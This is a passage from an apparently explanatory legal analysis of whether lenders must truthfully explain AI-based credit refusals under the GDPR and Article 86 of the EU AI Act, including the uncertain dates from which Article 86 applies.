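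|---|---|---|
| "Your income was too low." | Fails: the model does not score income | Fails: the lender did not apply this principle |
| "We refuse most people with low incomes." | Fails: true, but not the reason for this refusal | Fails: describes past results and not the procedure |
| "Your zip code counted against you." | Probably passes | Doubtful: says little about how the lender used it |
| "We would have approved you if you had lived in A." | Probably passes | Probably passes |

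The doubt about the third statement comes partly from *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice press release on the ruling. According to the press release, people must be able to understand both which of their data a company used and how it used them. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data were used, and the press release is not binding.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

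If a loan officer makes the final decision and does not rely heavily on the model, the decision may not count as solely automated under the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill this gap because it covers decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a lender would have to do so even if it bought its model.

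The article does not explicitly require an explanation to be accurate or to describe what the system "actually" did. But it would be odd to call a false explanation meaningful, and income is not a main element of a decision that depends only on zip code, so "income" would probably fail here too. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

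Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The Court's broad view of what counts as an automated decision probably reduces that effect further, because it brings more decisions under the GDPR.

It is uncertain when people can start using the right. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual, gave the date as 2 August 2026, when the AI Act was generally due to apply. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act to postpone many of its rules for high-risk systems, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the general date did not change. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and article 86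 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. They apply to credit models from 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that until then no credit model is legally high-risk and article 86 has nothing to apply to. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 date for another Chapter IX duty, the reporting of serious incidents, but does not mention article 86.

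An amended transitional rule gives lenders a stronger argument. High-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules begin to apply come under the act only if their design changes significantly after that date, with an exception for systems intended for public authorities. On this reading, a private lender that installed the redlining model before December 2027 and never redesigned it would not have to explain its decisions under article 86, though the GDPR would still require an explanation whenever the model alone made the decision.
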